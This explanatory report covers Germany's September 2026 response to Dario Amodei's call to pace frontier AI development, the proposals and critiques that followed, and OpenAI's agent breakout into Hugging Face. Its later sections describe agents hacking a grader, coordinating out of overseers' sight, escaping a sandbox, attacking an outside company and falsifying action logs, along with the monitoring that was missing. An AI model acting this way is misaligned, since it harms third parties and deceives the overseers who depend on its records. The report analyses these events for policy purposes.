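# Germany's September 2026 call for the US and China to take part in global AI oversight

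## What did the German digital ministry say on 14 September 2026?

On Monday 14 September 2026 a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry said that halting artificial intelligence (AI) development was not a viable option for Europe, and that effective international oversight of AI would need both the United States and China. The spokesperson was responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who had published an essay over the weekend asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The spokesperson added that the German government was taking the matter to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States but not China.

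The digital ministry is formally the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation, or BMDS from its German initials. It began work on 6 May 2025, according to *Ein Jahr Digitalministerium* (Bitkom, 2026), a review of its first year by the German digital industry's association. Karsten Wildberger, a Christian Democrat, runs it. In a speech to the German parliament for the first anniversary, *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Wildberger, 2026), he recalled starting with seven people and an empty office, and said the ministry had 550 staff, who had come from six ministries. Much of its work concerns how the German state runs. In a second *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Wildberger, 2026), given six days before the statement on AI, he opened his case for the 2027 budget with the example of a company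 that wants to expand and loses time waiting for a permit. The ministry also handles AI policy, which is presumably why it answered Amodei.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software over many steps rather than only answering questions. A test environment is an isolated computer system in which developers try out a model. Digital sovereignty is a country's or Europe's ability to build and run key digital technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The idea had gained urgency in June 2026, when, according to *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026), the US suspended access to Anthropic's latest models and French and German ministers issued a joint call to action. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United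 States, and the European Union also takes part in its meetings.

### The statement, point by point

No official text of the statement appears to be public, neither a ministry press release nor a transcript of the federal government's press conference that day. The remarks may well come from that press conference, since ministry spokespeople normally face the Berlin press together on Mondays, but the agencies' reports don't identify the setting or the speaker. The news agency Reuters reported the remarks, and its story seems to be available only in other outlets' versions. The fullest is 凤凰网's *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行 有效监管需中美参与* (2026), a Chinese version on the news site Phoenix, online by mid-afternoon Berlin time. A shorter version, B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026), is a digest of Reuters by the Danish agency Ritzau. Turkey's state news agency also carried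 a report from Berlin that day, Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*. All English quotations from the statement are therefore translations, some of them made from text that had already been translated.

The spokesperson began by rejecting a halt to development. 凤凰网 quotes the spokesperson, in translation, as saying "We do not think halting development is a viable option for Europe", and the Danish version in B.T. is nearly identical. The statement was about Europe, but the spokesperson represented one German ministry, and nothing in the reports suggests that other European governments had agreed to it. The line under B.T.'s headline, which says Germany objects "on Europe's behalf", is the editors' interpretation.

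The spokesperson gave digital sovereignty as the reason, saying that strengthening it requires more AI development and more innovation. The spokesperson did not explain the link, but presumably a region that relies on foreign suppliers will keep relying on them if it stops building. This argument is strongest against a halt that binds only Europe, because Europe would then fall further behind. It is weaker against a worldwide halt because the leaders would stop too, though Europe would stay dependent and lose the chance to catch up.

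According to 凤凰网, the spokesperson said the ministry was watching AI developments around the world very closely and took the public warnings of leading developers seriously. Anadolu Ajansı attributed the same position to the German government as a whole.

The spokesperson also said that AI able to escape its test environment and reach other systems on its own would be a "completely new threat scenario" and would call for new policy. 凤凰网 and Anadolu Ajansı both put the phrase in quotation marks, in unrelated languages, so it is probably close to what the spokesperson said. The "would" is a little odd, because such an escape had already happened. In July OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the technology company Hugging Face. Wildberger had called this "very alarming" in a Reuters interview on 30 July,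 carried in Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). The conditional may simply reflect a press office's caution or the use of reported speech. Neither 凤凰网 nor Anadolu Ajansı indicates what the new policy might be.

The spokesperson endorsed international coordination on AI governance and said that effective oversight would need the United States and China to take part. The spokesperson added that the German government was pursuing the issue within the G7.

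Much of this was already the minister's position. In the July interview, Wildberger had asked for stronger safeguards and for faster progress towards European self-sufficiency in AI, on which he said it was "five minutes to midnight". Asharq Al-Awsat's version of the interview does not include the September statement's rejection of a halt or its remark about the United States and China.

### Where the reports differ

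| Report | What is not viable for Europe | The US and China | The G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, from Reuters | Halting development | Effective oversight would need both | The government is already pushing the issue there |
| Anadolu Ajansı | Stopping the work | Both must be part of the process | Berlin will raise the issue there |
| B.T., from Ritzau and Reuters | A "limitation" in the headline and first line, a halt in the quotation | No mention | No mention |

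We can infer little from Ritzau's omission of the last two points, because its item is only a few sentences long and an editor in Copenhagen cut the Reuters story to the part that made a headline. A Danish reader would have learned that Germany opposed curbs on AI, but not that it also supported international oversight.

On the G7, 凤凰网 describes something under way, while Anadolu Ajansı uses the future tense. Both could be faithful, because German speakers often use the present tense for things they are about to do. The original may have been a sentence like "we are bringing this up at G7 level", which could be translated either way, but this is a guess because neither outlet quotes the German.

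There is some outside evidence that Germany had discussed AI at the G7 before September. At the group's June summit, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he hoped for "an intensive co-ordination with the American government" on AI, so that the potential of the new technologies would be open to all countries, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). He was talking about access to the most advanced American models and Europe's need to catch up, not about oversight of those models or a role for China. German officials may already have been raising those two subjects in less public meetings, but Merz's remarks are not evidence of it.

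The ministry may not have used the word "halt". *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026), a report on the financial site FinanzNachrichten.de, quotes part of the original German, beginning "Das sehen wir für Europa als nicht" (roughly, "We see that, for Europe, as not"). This appears to be the same sentence that Reuters relayed, but its object is only "das" ("that"), which the German reporter explained in the previous sentence as a push by leading American AI companies to throttle research and development. In the versions that go back to Reuters, the quotation itself contains the words "halting development".

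If the spokesperson did say only "that", then what the ministry rejected depends on the question it was answering, which the agencies did not report. Amodei had asked for slower progress, and a government can reject a full stop while accepting a slower pace. Anadolu Ajansı mixes the two. In its report, the developers call for a "slowdown", the ministry answers that stopping the work is not viable, and the next sentence contrasts digital sovereignty with a "short-term pause". "Halt" is still the best-attested word, since it appears inside the quotation in both relays of Reuters and Anadolu's paraphrase agrees with it. But it would be rash to conclude from that word either that the ministry had carefully left room for a slowdown or that it had ruled one out.

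The Reuters story, as relayed by 凤凰网, described the German statement as a response to leading developers' appeals for safeguards for increasingly powerful systems. The developers made those appeals, and Reuters summarized them. The ministry's closest remark, about new policy for AI that leaves its test environment, concerns only one kind of failure and does not commit Germany to safeguards on powerful systems in general.

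### Invitation, condition or observation?

Anadolu's headline said Germany "asked" the United States and China to join in the oversight of AI, which goes further than the article itself. In the article, the ministry stated that effective international oversight requires the inclusion of both countries. The reports mention no message to Washington or Beijing, and no body or negotiation that the two could join. The one forum the spokesperson did name has no Chinese member.

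If oversight works only with both the US and China in it, their participation is a condition of its success. But the reports do not show that Germany made their participation a condition of its own support for international rules. In 凤凰网's report, Germany's endorsement of international coordination comes first and has no conditions attached. *德國：停止AI發展非選項* (2026), from the Epoch Times in Taiwan (台灣大紀元), a weaker source, also reports that Germany supports stronger international oversight of AI.

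Reading the remark as an observation, placed between a statement of support and a plan to talk to allies, best fits the wording. It also fits two later comments by Thomas Jarzombek, the ministry's parliamentary state secretary (a member of parliament who assists the minister), neither of which suggests that the ministry was about to launch a diplomatic initiative. On Tuesday, 15 September, Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026) reported his warning that Europe was concentrating too much on regulation and falling behind the United States and China in AI development. His view of the two countries as competitors is compatible with Monday's statement, in which the ministry treated them as indispensable partners. Two days later he told the Berlin broadcaster rbb not to expect simple solutions to the dangers of AI, according to *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026).

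A government that says "nothing will function without Washington and Beijing" may be explaining why it is about to press them, or why it will do little until they act. The remark about the G7 makes the first reading slightly more likely, at least for Washington.

### What the statement left open

The reports mention no treaty or institution, existing or new, that would carry out the oversight. They give no deadline and no threshold, such as a level of capability or computing power, above which a frontier model would be subject to oversight. They do not discuss verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an AI agreement, although any arrangement between the United States and China would have to address it. They do not mention the European Union's AI Act. Amodei had also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but the reports record no German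 response to that proposal.

The news agencies may have caused some of these gaps by cutting the spokesperson's remarks. A wire story on such remarks has room for five or six sentences, and a reporter will cut a reference to the AI Act before a line about China. But a concrete proposal for a treaty or an oversight agency would have been the main news, and it is hard to believe that both Reuters and Anadolu would have left it out.

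It is unclear what kind of oversight the ministry meant. 凤凰网 uses 监管, which covers both making rules and supervising those who must follow them. Anadolu Ajansı uses *denetim*, which is closer to inspection or audit. Binding limits on what companies may build would require much more of the US and China than shared inspections would. As far as the reports show, the spokesperson did not say which Germany meant.

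## What had Anthropic proposed, and did the ministry's answer address it?

If the spokesperson did say "halting", as Reuters reported, the ministry rejected something Amodei had not asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to align their models (make sure they do what their developers intend) and build safeguards, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He also wrote that progress would still seem fast.

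Amodei published the essay on his personal website on Saturday 12 September, after a week in which Anthropic employees had publicly warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Puel (2026), commenting in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, describes the essay as a change of mind. In January Amodei had called AI an existential risk but thought it fundamentally impossible to slow or stop its development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. The ministry made much the same argument in September, but about Europe holding back rather than democracies.

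Amodei linked the phrase "pacing the frontier", which he did not coin, to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that slowing down would be an option. Two months later, Amodei wanted companies to use that option.

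### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems if left unchecked.

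His other reason was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

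Of the two reasons, the incident is better documented than recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily check how much AI speeds up research inside a company, and the figure of six to twelve months is Amodei's own estimate. But recursive self-improvement is the stronger reason to slow down. Better test environments might stop agents from escaping, but they wouldn't by themselves give safety researchers more time, and those researchers fall further behind with every generation if each model speeds up the development of the next.

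Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown earlier. He wrote that a pause made little sense when campaigners called for one in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thought that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

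### The three steps

The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as the evaluation organisation METR, lasting access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. They would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Amodei regarded this access as the key to verifying any promise about pace, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether a company had slowed down as it claimed. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

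Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Puel describes it as the first time an AI laboratory had promised measures on its own, but calls the measures modest. That seems fair, since evaluators can find out that a company is moving too fast, but their presence doesn't slow it down.

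Amodei called the next step democratic coordination, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He conceded that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

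The last step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democratic governments would try to work with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. As ABC News reports, Amodei set out several levels of agreement:

- The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
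- A harder one is an agreement to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
- Harder still is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

He argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage if it slows its AI development from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side with its deterrent. The comparison works only if the speed can be measured. An inspector can count missiles, but only people inside a company can observe how fast its models improve one another, which is another reason evaluators matter to the plan.

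Amodei wrote that some steps may be much harder than others and that they don't have to happen strictly in order. So the plan doesn't require China's agreement before anything else can happen.

### Who endorsed it

The leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours that Saturday, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. They were Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as a supporter and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as a dissenter. Huang spoke two days before the essay came out, so he was presumably objecting to the idea of a slowdown and not to Amodei's plan.

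Altman's support was the most specific. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reports. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with AI safety. This differs a little from Amodei's view that some kinds of coordination need the government's help, though Altman may only have meant that a company can do a good deal alone, which Amodei also believed.

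Chief executives risk little by endorsing a slower pace until somebody sets one. The Associated Press named competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Donald Trump as obstacles to a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

### How well the ministry's answer fits

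The ministry accepted part of Amodei's diagnosis, since its remark about AI that escapes test environments is close to his worry about the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. The spokesperson also called the threats from AI a "paradigm shift", according to a Slovak agency report, Teraz.sk's *Berlín berie vážne varovania amerických vývojárov umelej inteligencie* (2026).

None of the reports includes any comment from the ministry on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds AI. This may be the most important gap, because it was Amodei's main reason for wanting everyone to slow down. A government that worries about AI escaping but not about runaway acceleration could consistently ask for stricter testing rules without seeing a need to slow development.

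The ministry probably said nothing about embedded evaluators, rather than saying something that was cut from the story. 凤凰网's version of the Reuters story mentions Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies, so the reporter had the idea in mind, and a German view of it would have been an obvious thing to include. Germany also had little reason to avoid the subject, because evaluators don't slow down European companies and most of them would work inside American ones. It could have welcomed the idea and asked for some of the evaluators to be European.

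The reports don't mention common standards among democracies either, though Germany, as a democracy, would have had a role in that part of the plan without waiting for China. The ministry's remark about the G7 comes closest, but the spokesperson linked the G7 to oversight in general, not to standards for companies.

The ministry and Amodei agreed most clearly on global coordination, which both thought would have to include the United States and China. Amodei saw an agreement with authoritarian governments as the hardest part of a plan whose other parts could start at once. The ministry, by contrast, said oversight could be effective only if both countries took part, and did not say what would be worth doing without them.

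A more charitable reading is that the ministry understood the difference between pacing and a halt but thought it mattered little for Europe. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure an American reader, but to a German digital ministry the American lead is the problem. Jarzombek's warning in the Rhein-Zeitung ran under a headline about Europe becoming a spectator in AI, and Wildberger was still saying in November that Europe had to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Wildberger* (2026). If everyone slows down by the same proportion, Europe remains behind and stays dependent for longer. *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* partly supports this reading, since it reports a push to throttle development, which is less than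 a halt.

But this reading works only if the limits would also apply to companies that are behind. Pacing applies to the frontier, so if the leading American companies slow down and a European company a year behind them does not, the gap shrinks, which should please Europe. Amodei wrote of frontier companies "within democratic countries", which may or may not include a European developer, depending on how "frontier" is defined. The ministry could have welcomed a slower frontier as long as companies that were catching up stayed exempt, and that would have served digital sovereignty better than the answer it gave. The charitable reading explains why a spokesperson might treat the two ideas as one, but the proposal still deserved a fuller reply.

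### Does pacing serve the companies in the lead?

The French AI company Mistral was less polite than the ministry. On 15 September it accused some companies of using the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had already made the charge in June, before the essay appeared. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up, and spoke of "marketing of fear". Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026) reports that he told CNBC at the end of September that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down.

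Mensch made two separate complaints. One was about regulatory capture, in which companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. Companies with large revenues can afford audits, evaluators and mandatory tests more easily than smaller ones. If the leading companies agreed to limit their speed, each could also earn more from its existing models. In his other complaint, about negligence, Mensch accepted that something had gone wrong but asked why companies that did not cause it should bear the consequences. A competitor with a clean record would resent Amodei's request that every company behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own fault.

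Mistral has its own interests, since it sells itself as the European alternative to American AI and a slowdown that covered it would hurt its business. But critics without a commercial stake raised similar doubts. In Germany, the interview in Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?* starts from the question of why companies would demand rules that might restrict them. In the United States, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

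Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom, but objected to leaving the remedy with the companies. In a newsletter on the same theme, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also criticized the comparison with banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores them, but METR has no such power over Anthropic.

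The simplest reply from Amodei's defenders is that a self-interested warning can still be true, and people without shares in Anthropic have issued similar ones. On the day of the ministry's statement, the Science Media Center, which supplies German journalists with expert comment, published the views of nine researchers, including the computer scientist Kristian Kersting. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026), the center summarised the comments as saying that researchers favour regulation and evaluation, and that the risks are real but hard to measure. This supports oversight but does not by itself support a slower pace.

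A better reply is that Amodei was already asking governments in June to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. A company that wanted only to police itself would hardly ask for that. Rules that cover only the most capable models would also affect Anthropic and its closest rivals first, and might not apply to Mistral at all.

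The charge of regulatory capture is therefore strongest against coordination among companies, where the leaders would negotiate limits with one another, and weakest against public rules with a high threshold. If lawmakers set the threshold low, or leave it unchanged as the field advances, the rules will eventually cover companies that are trying to catch up, so Mensch's suspicion is reasonable until someone specifies the threshold.

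### What Part 2 added

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", which is nearly the ministry's position. He gave partly different reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believed that companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

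He then proposed five principles for American legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in some detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
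3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One way to do it is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

This partly answers Karpf's objection. With a law behind them, evaluators would be much more like bank supervisors. Amodei now wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single defector could put the public at risk. He also wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, agreed with both points. A company trying to capture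 its regulator would normally prefer one lenient national rule and protection from lawsuits instead.

Amodei's proposals on China would reassure a European critic less. He proposed combining domestic regulation with strict export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The aim is to let the United States slow down while keeping its lead. These measures target China, not Europe, but Amodei did not explain how a democratic ally without frontier companies of its own would narrow the gap.

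Anthropic also took steps of its own. It had begun working with embedded evaluators. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it would wait 14 days before using the model for research on improving future ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

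The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic wants only its rivals to slow down. But it is much shorter than the year or two Amodei argued for gaining in September, and Anthropic chose its length and could choose differently next time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticised the company from the opposite side to Mistral. Amodei's theory is that Anthropic, by leading, pulls other companies towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", and so sees little gain in a strategy that also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI.

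Legislation would have to come from Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. The policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy told Stanton that some Republicans might now work with Democrats on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed.

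## Why did the ministry speak of AI leaving its test environment?

The remark about AI escaping its test environment is the easiest of the spokesperson's 14 September statements to trace to an event. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. Nine days later, Wildberger gave Reuters an interview about the incident, and the September remark is close to what he said then.

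### Why developers test models in closed systems

An agent issues commands to a computer, so a developer testing a new model has to run those commands somewhere. OpenAI uses sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what code a model can run and whether its actions affect anything outside, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its own investigation.

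Isolation matters most in cybersecurity tests. Developers ask a model to attack software to learn how dangerous it is before they choose safeguards for its release. They also switch off some safeguards during the test, because testers learn little about the abilities of a model that refuses to attack. The closed environment is then the main barrier between the model and real targets.

OpenAI's environment was not completely closed. Models could install software packages through an internal service, which had limited internet access to download them. OpenAI also meant most of its agents to work in isolation from one another. Both kinds of separation failed in 2026, when agents reached the outside world and each other.

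### From the first note to the break-in

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, an agent had used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But the people who handled the first security incident, on 5 July, were dealing with an outage caused by heavy agent activity, and did not know that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered. They closed the one route they knew about, rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and let the cybersecurity tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signs.

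The test behind the break-in was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions told the agents that any other approach would count as a failure. But many of the tasks can't be done that way. The share may be 30 to 40%, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed to study the incident. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

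An agent with an impossible task started a new board on 8 July. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying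 to fool that scorer. Some deliberately ruined their own runs to gather information for the others.

The agents' search for clues about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task, and a few refused, one calling it "clearly unethical". But METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

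The agents did not need to do all this even to cheat. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

### What was damaged, and who noticed

The agents stole credentials, read an internal database, reached source code and gained administrative control over several groups of servers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, which draws on Hugging Face's technical account of 27 July. The only customer content they accessed was a set of answers to cybersecurity challenges. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The damage was therefore small compared with the access. An intruder intent on harm could probably have done much more with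 administrative control of servers that so many developers rely on.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, using monitoring software that relies on AI to pick out real alarms. It cut the agents off on 13 July and went public on 16 July, still not knowing whose agents they were. At OpenAI, agents kept breaking into the company's own research systems until an alert on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), who reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled because of the attack. OpenAI disclosed the case publicly the next day, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

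### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI and METR published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It partly blamed the model's training, in which agents had learned to cheat for reward, keep going on impossible tasks, communicate without permission and adopt goals from one another. It also blamed gaps in its safeguards. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

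METR's report explains the attack slightly differently from OpenAI. OpenAI said a primary driver was agents looking up solutions online. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many already had the answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

METR also found that some agents had falsified the record of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed one command while the agent ran another. The cases METR found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning suggests the falsification was meant to fool the scorer, not people. But investigators depend on these records, and METR could not rule out subtler falsification.

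Its inquiry had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They said they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies, so the estimate that monitoring would have caught the agents in time comes only from OpenAI.

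Shortly before this inquiry, METR had asked AI companies to systematically track such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then METR had listed 44 cases in which agents did things their users had not wanted, got out of test environments or made up results.

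### Wildberger's interview of 30 July

Wildberger spoke to Reuters almost a month before these reports came out, when public accounts still described a single agent. "We all need to take this incident very, very seriously," he said, in Asharq Al-Awsat's version of the interview. He found it "very alarming" that the agent had become autonomous and penetrated other systems. The crucial question for him was "To what extent can we maintain control and truly manage them?" He also said the incident had helped start an international debate about prevention and security standards.

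He then spent at least as much of the interview on European industry. He argued that Europe should rely less on foreign AI providers because it has little insight into what their systems can do and could lose access to them at short notice. He wanted Europe to build systems that compete at the frontier. He asked why more European companies were not investing in data centres, which he said politicians could not deliver alone. Energy in Germany costs more than in some other markets, he said, but not prohibitively so, and "good money can still be made" if investors develop more appetite for risk.

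The link between the incident and self-sufficiency is weaker than he made it sound. An American agent can still harm a European company however good Europe's own models are, and a European developer of frontier models would have to run the same dangerous tests. Self-sufficiency would, however, give Europe knowledge of the models and legal authority over the company that runs them.

Hugging Face's experience is a better argument for his view. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model that it could run on its own machines, and advised other companies to have such a model ready. This supports having control over one's own tools, though GLM-5.2 came from the Chinese developer Z.ai, not from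 Europe.

The September statement closely resembles Wildberger's July interview. In July he was alarmed by an agent that had acted autonomously and penetrated other systems. In September, according to 凤凰网, the ministry warned of AI that can break out of a test environment and access other systems by itself. Both times the ministry combined a safety warning with a call for more AI development in Europe. The spokesperson went further than Wildberger, who had asked for safeguards, by asking for new policy.

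By September the ministry could also have read the findings of 26 August, but its remark mentions none of them, such as hundreds of agents working together or a company failing for weeks to recognise its own agents' activity. The ministry was probably repeating its minister's position rather than reacting to the investigations, though it gave reporters only a few sentences, so the omission is weak evidence.

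### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In the essay the ministry was responding to, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and linked to Anthropic's account of incidents during its cybersecurity tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). "Breakout" is The Indian Express's word. A model can enter an outside network by defeating a barrier or because there was no barrier, and entry alone doesn't show which happened.

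A regulator needs to know whether an AI broke through a barrier or the barrier was missing, though it makes no difference to the company whose systems are broken into. A missing barrier is a human mistake, which a checklist or an inspection can catch before the test begins. OpenAI, however, had tested its sandbox and thought it sound, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Taken literally, the ministry's remark covers only AI that breaks out, not a test that somebody connected to the internet by mistake.

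### How new was the threat by September?

The remark's conditional wording does not necessarily mean that the ministry had overlooked the July incident. The verbs in 凤凰网 and Anadolu Ajansı (将构成 and *oluşturacağı*) can mean "will constitute" as well as "would constitute", and the spokesperson was probably describing a type of threat that governments would have to plan for.

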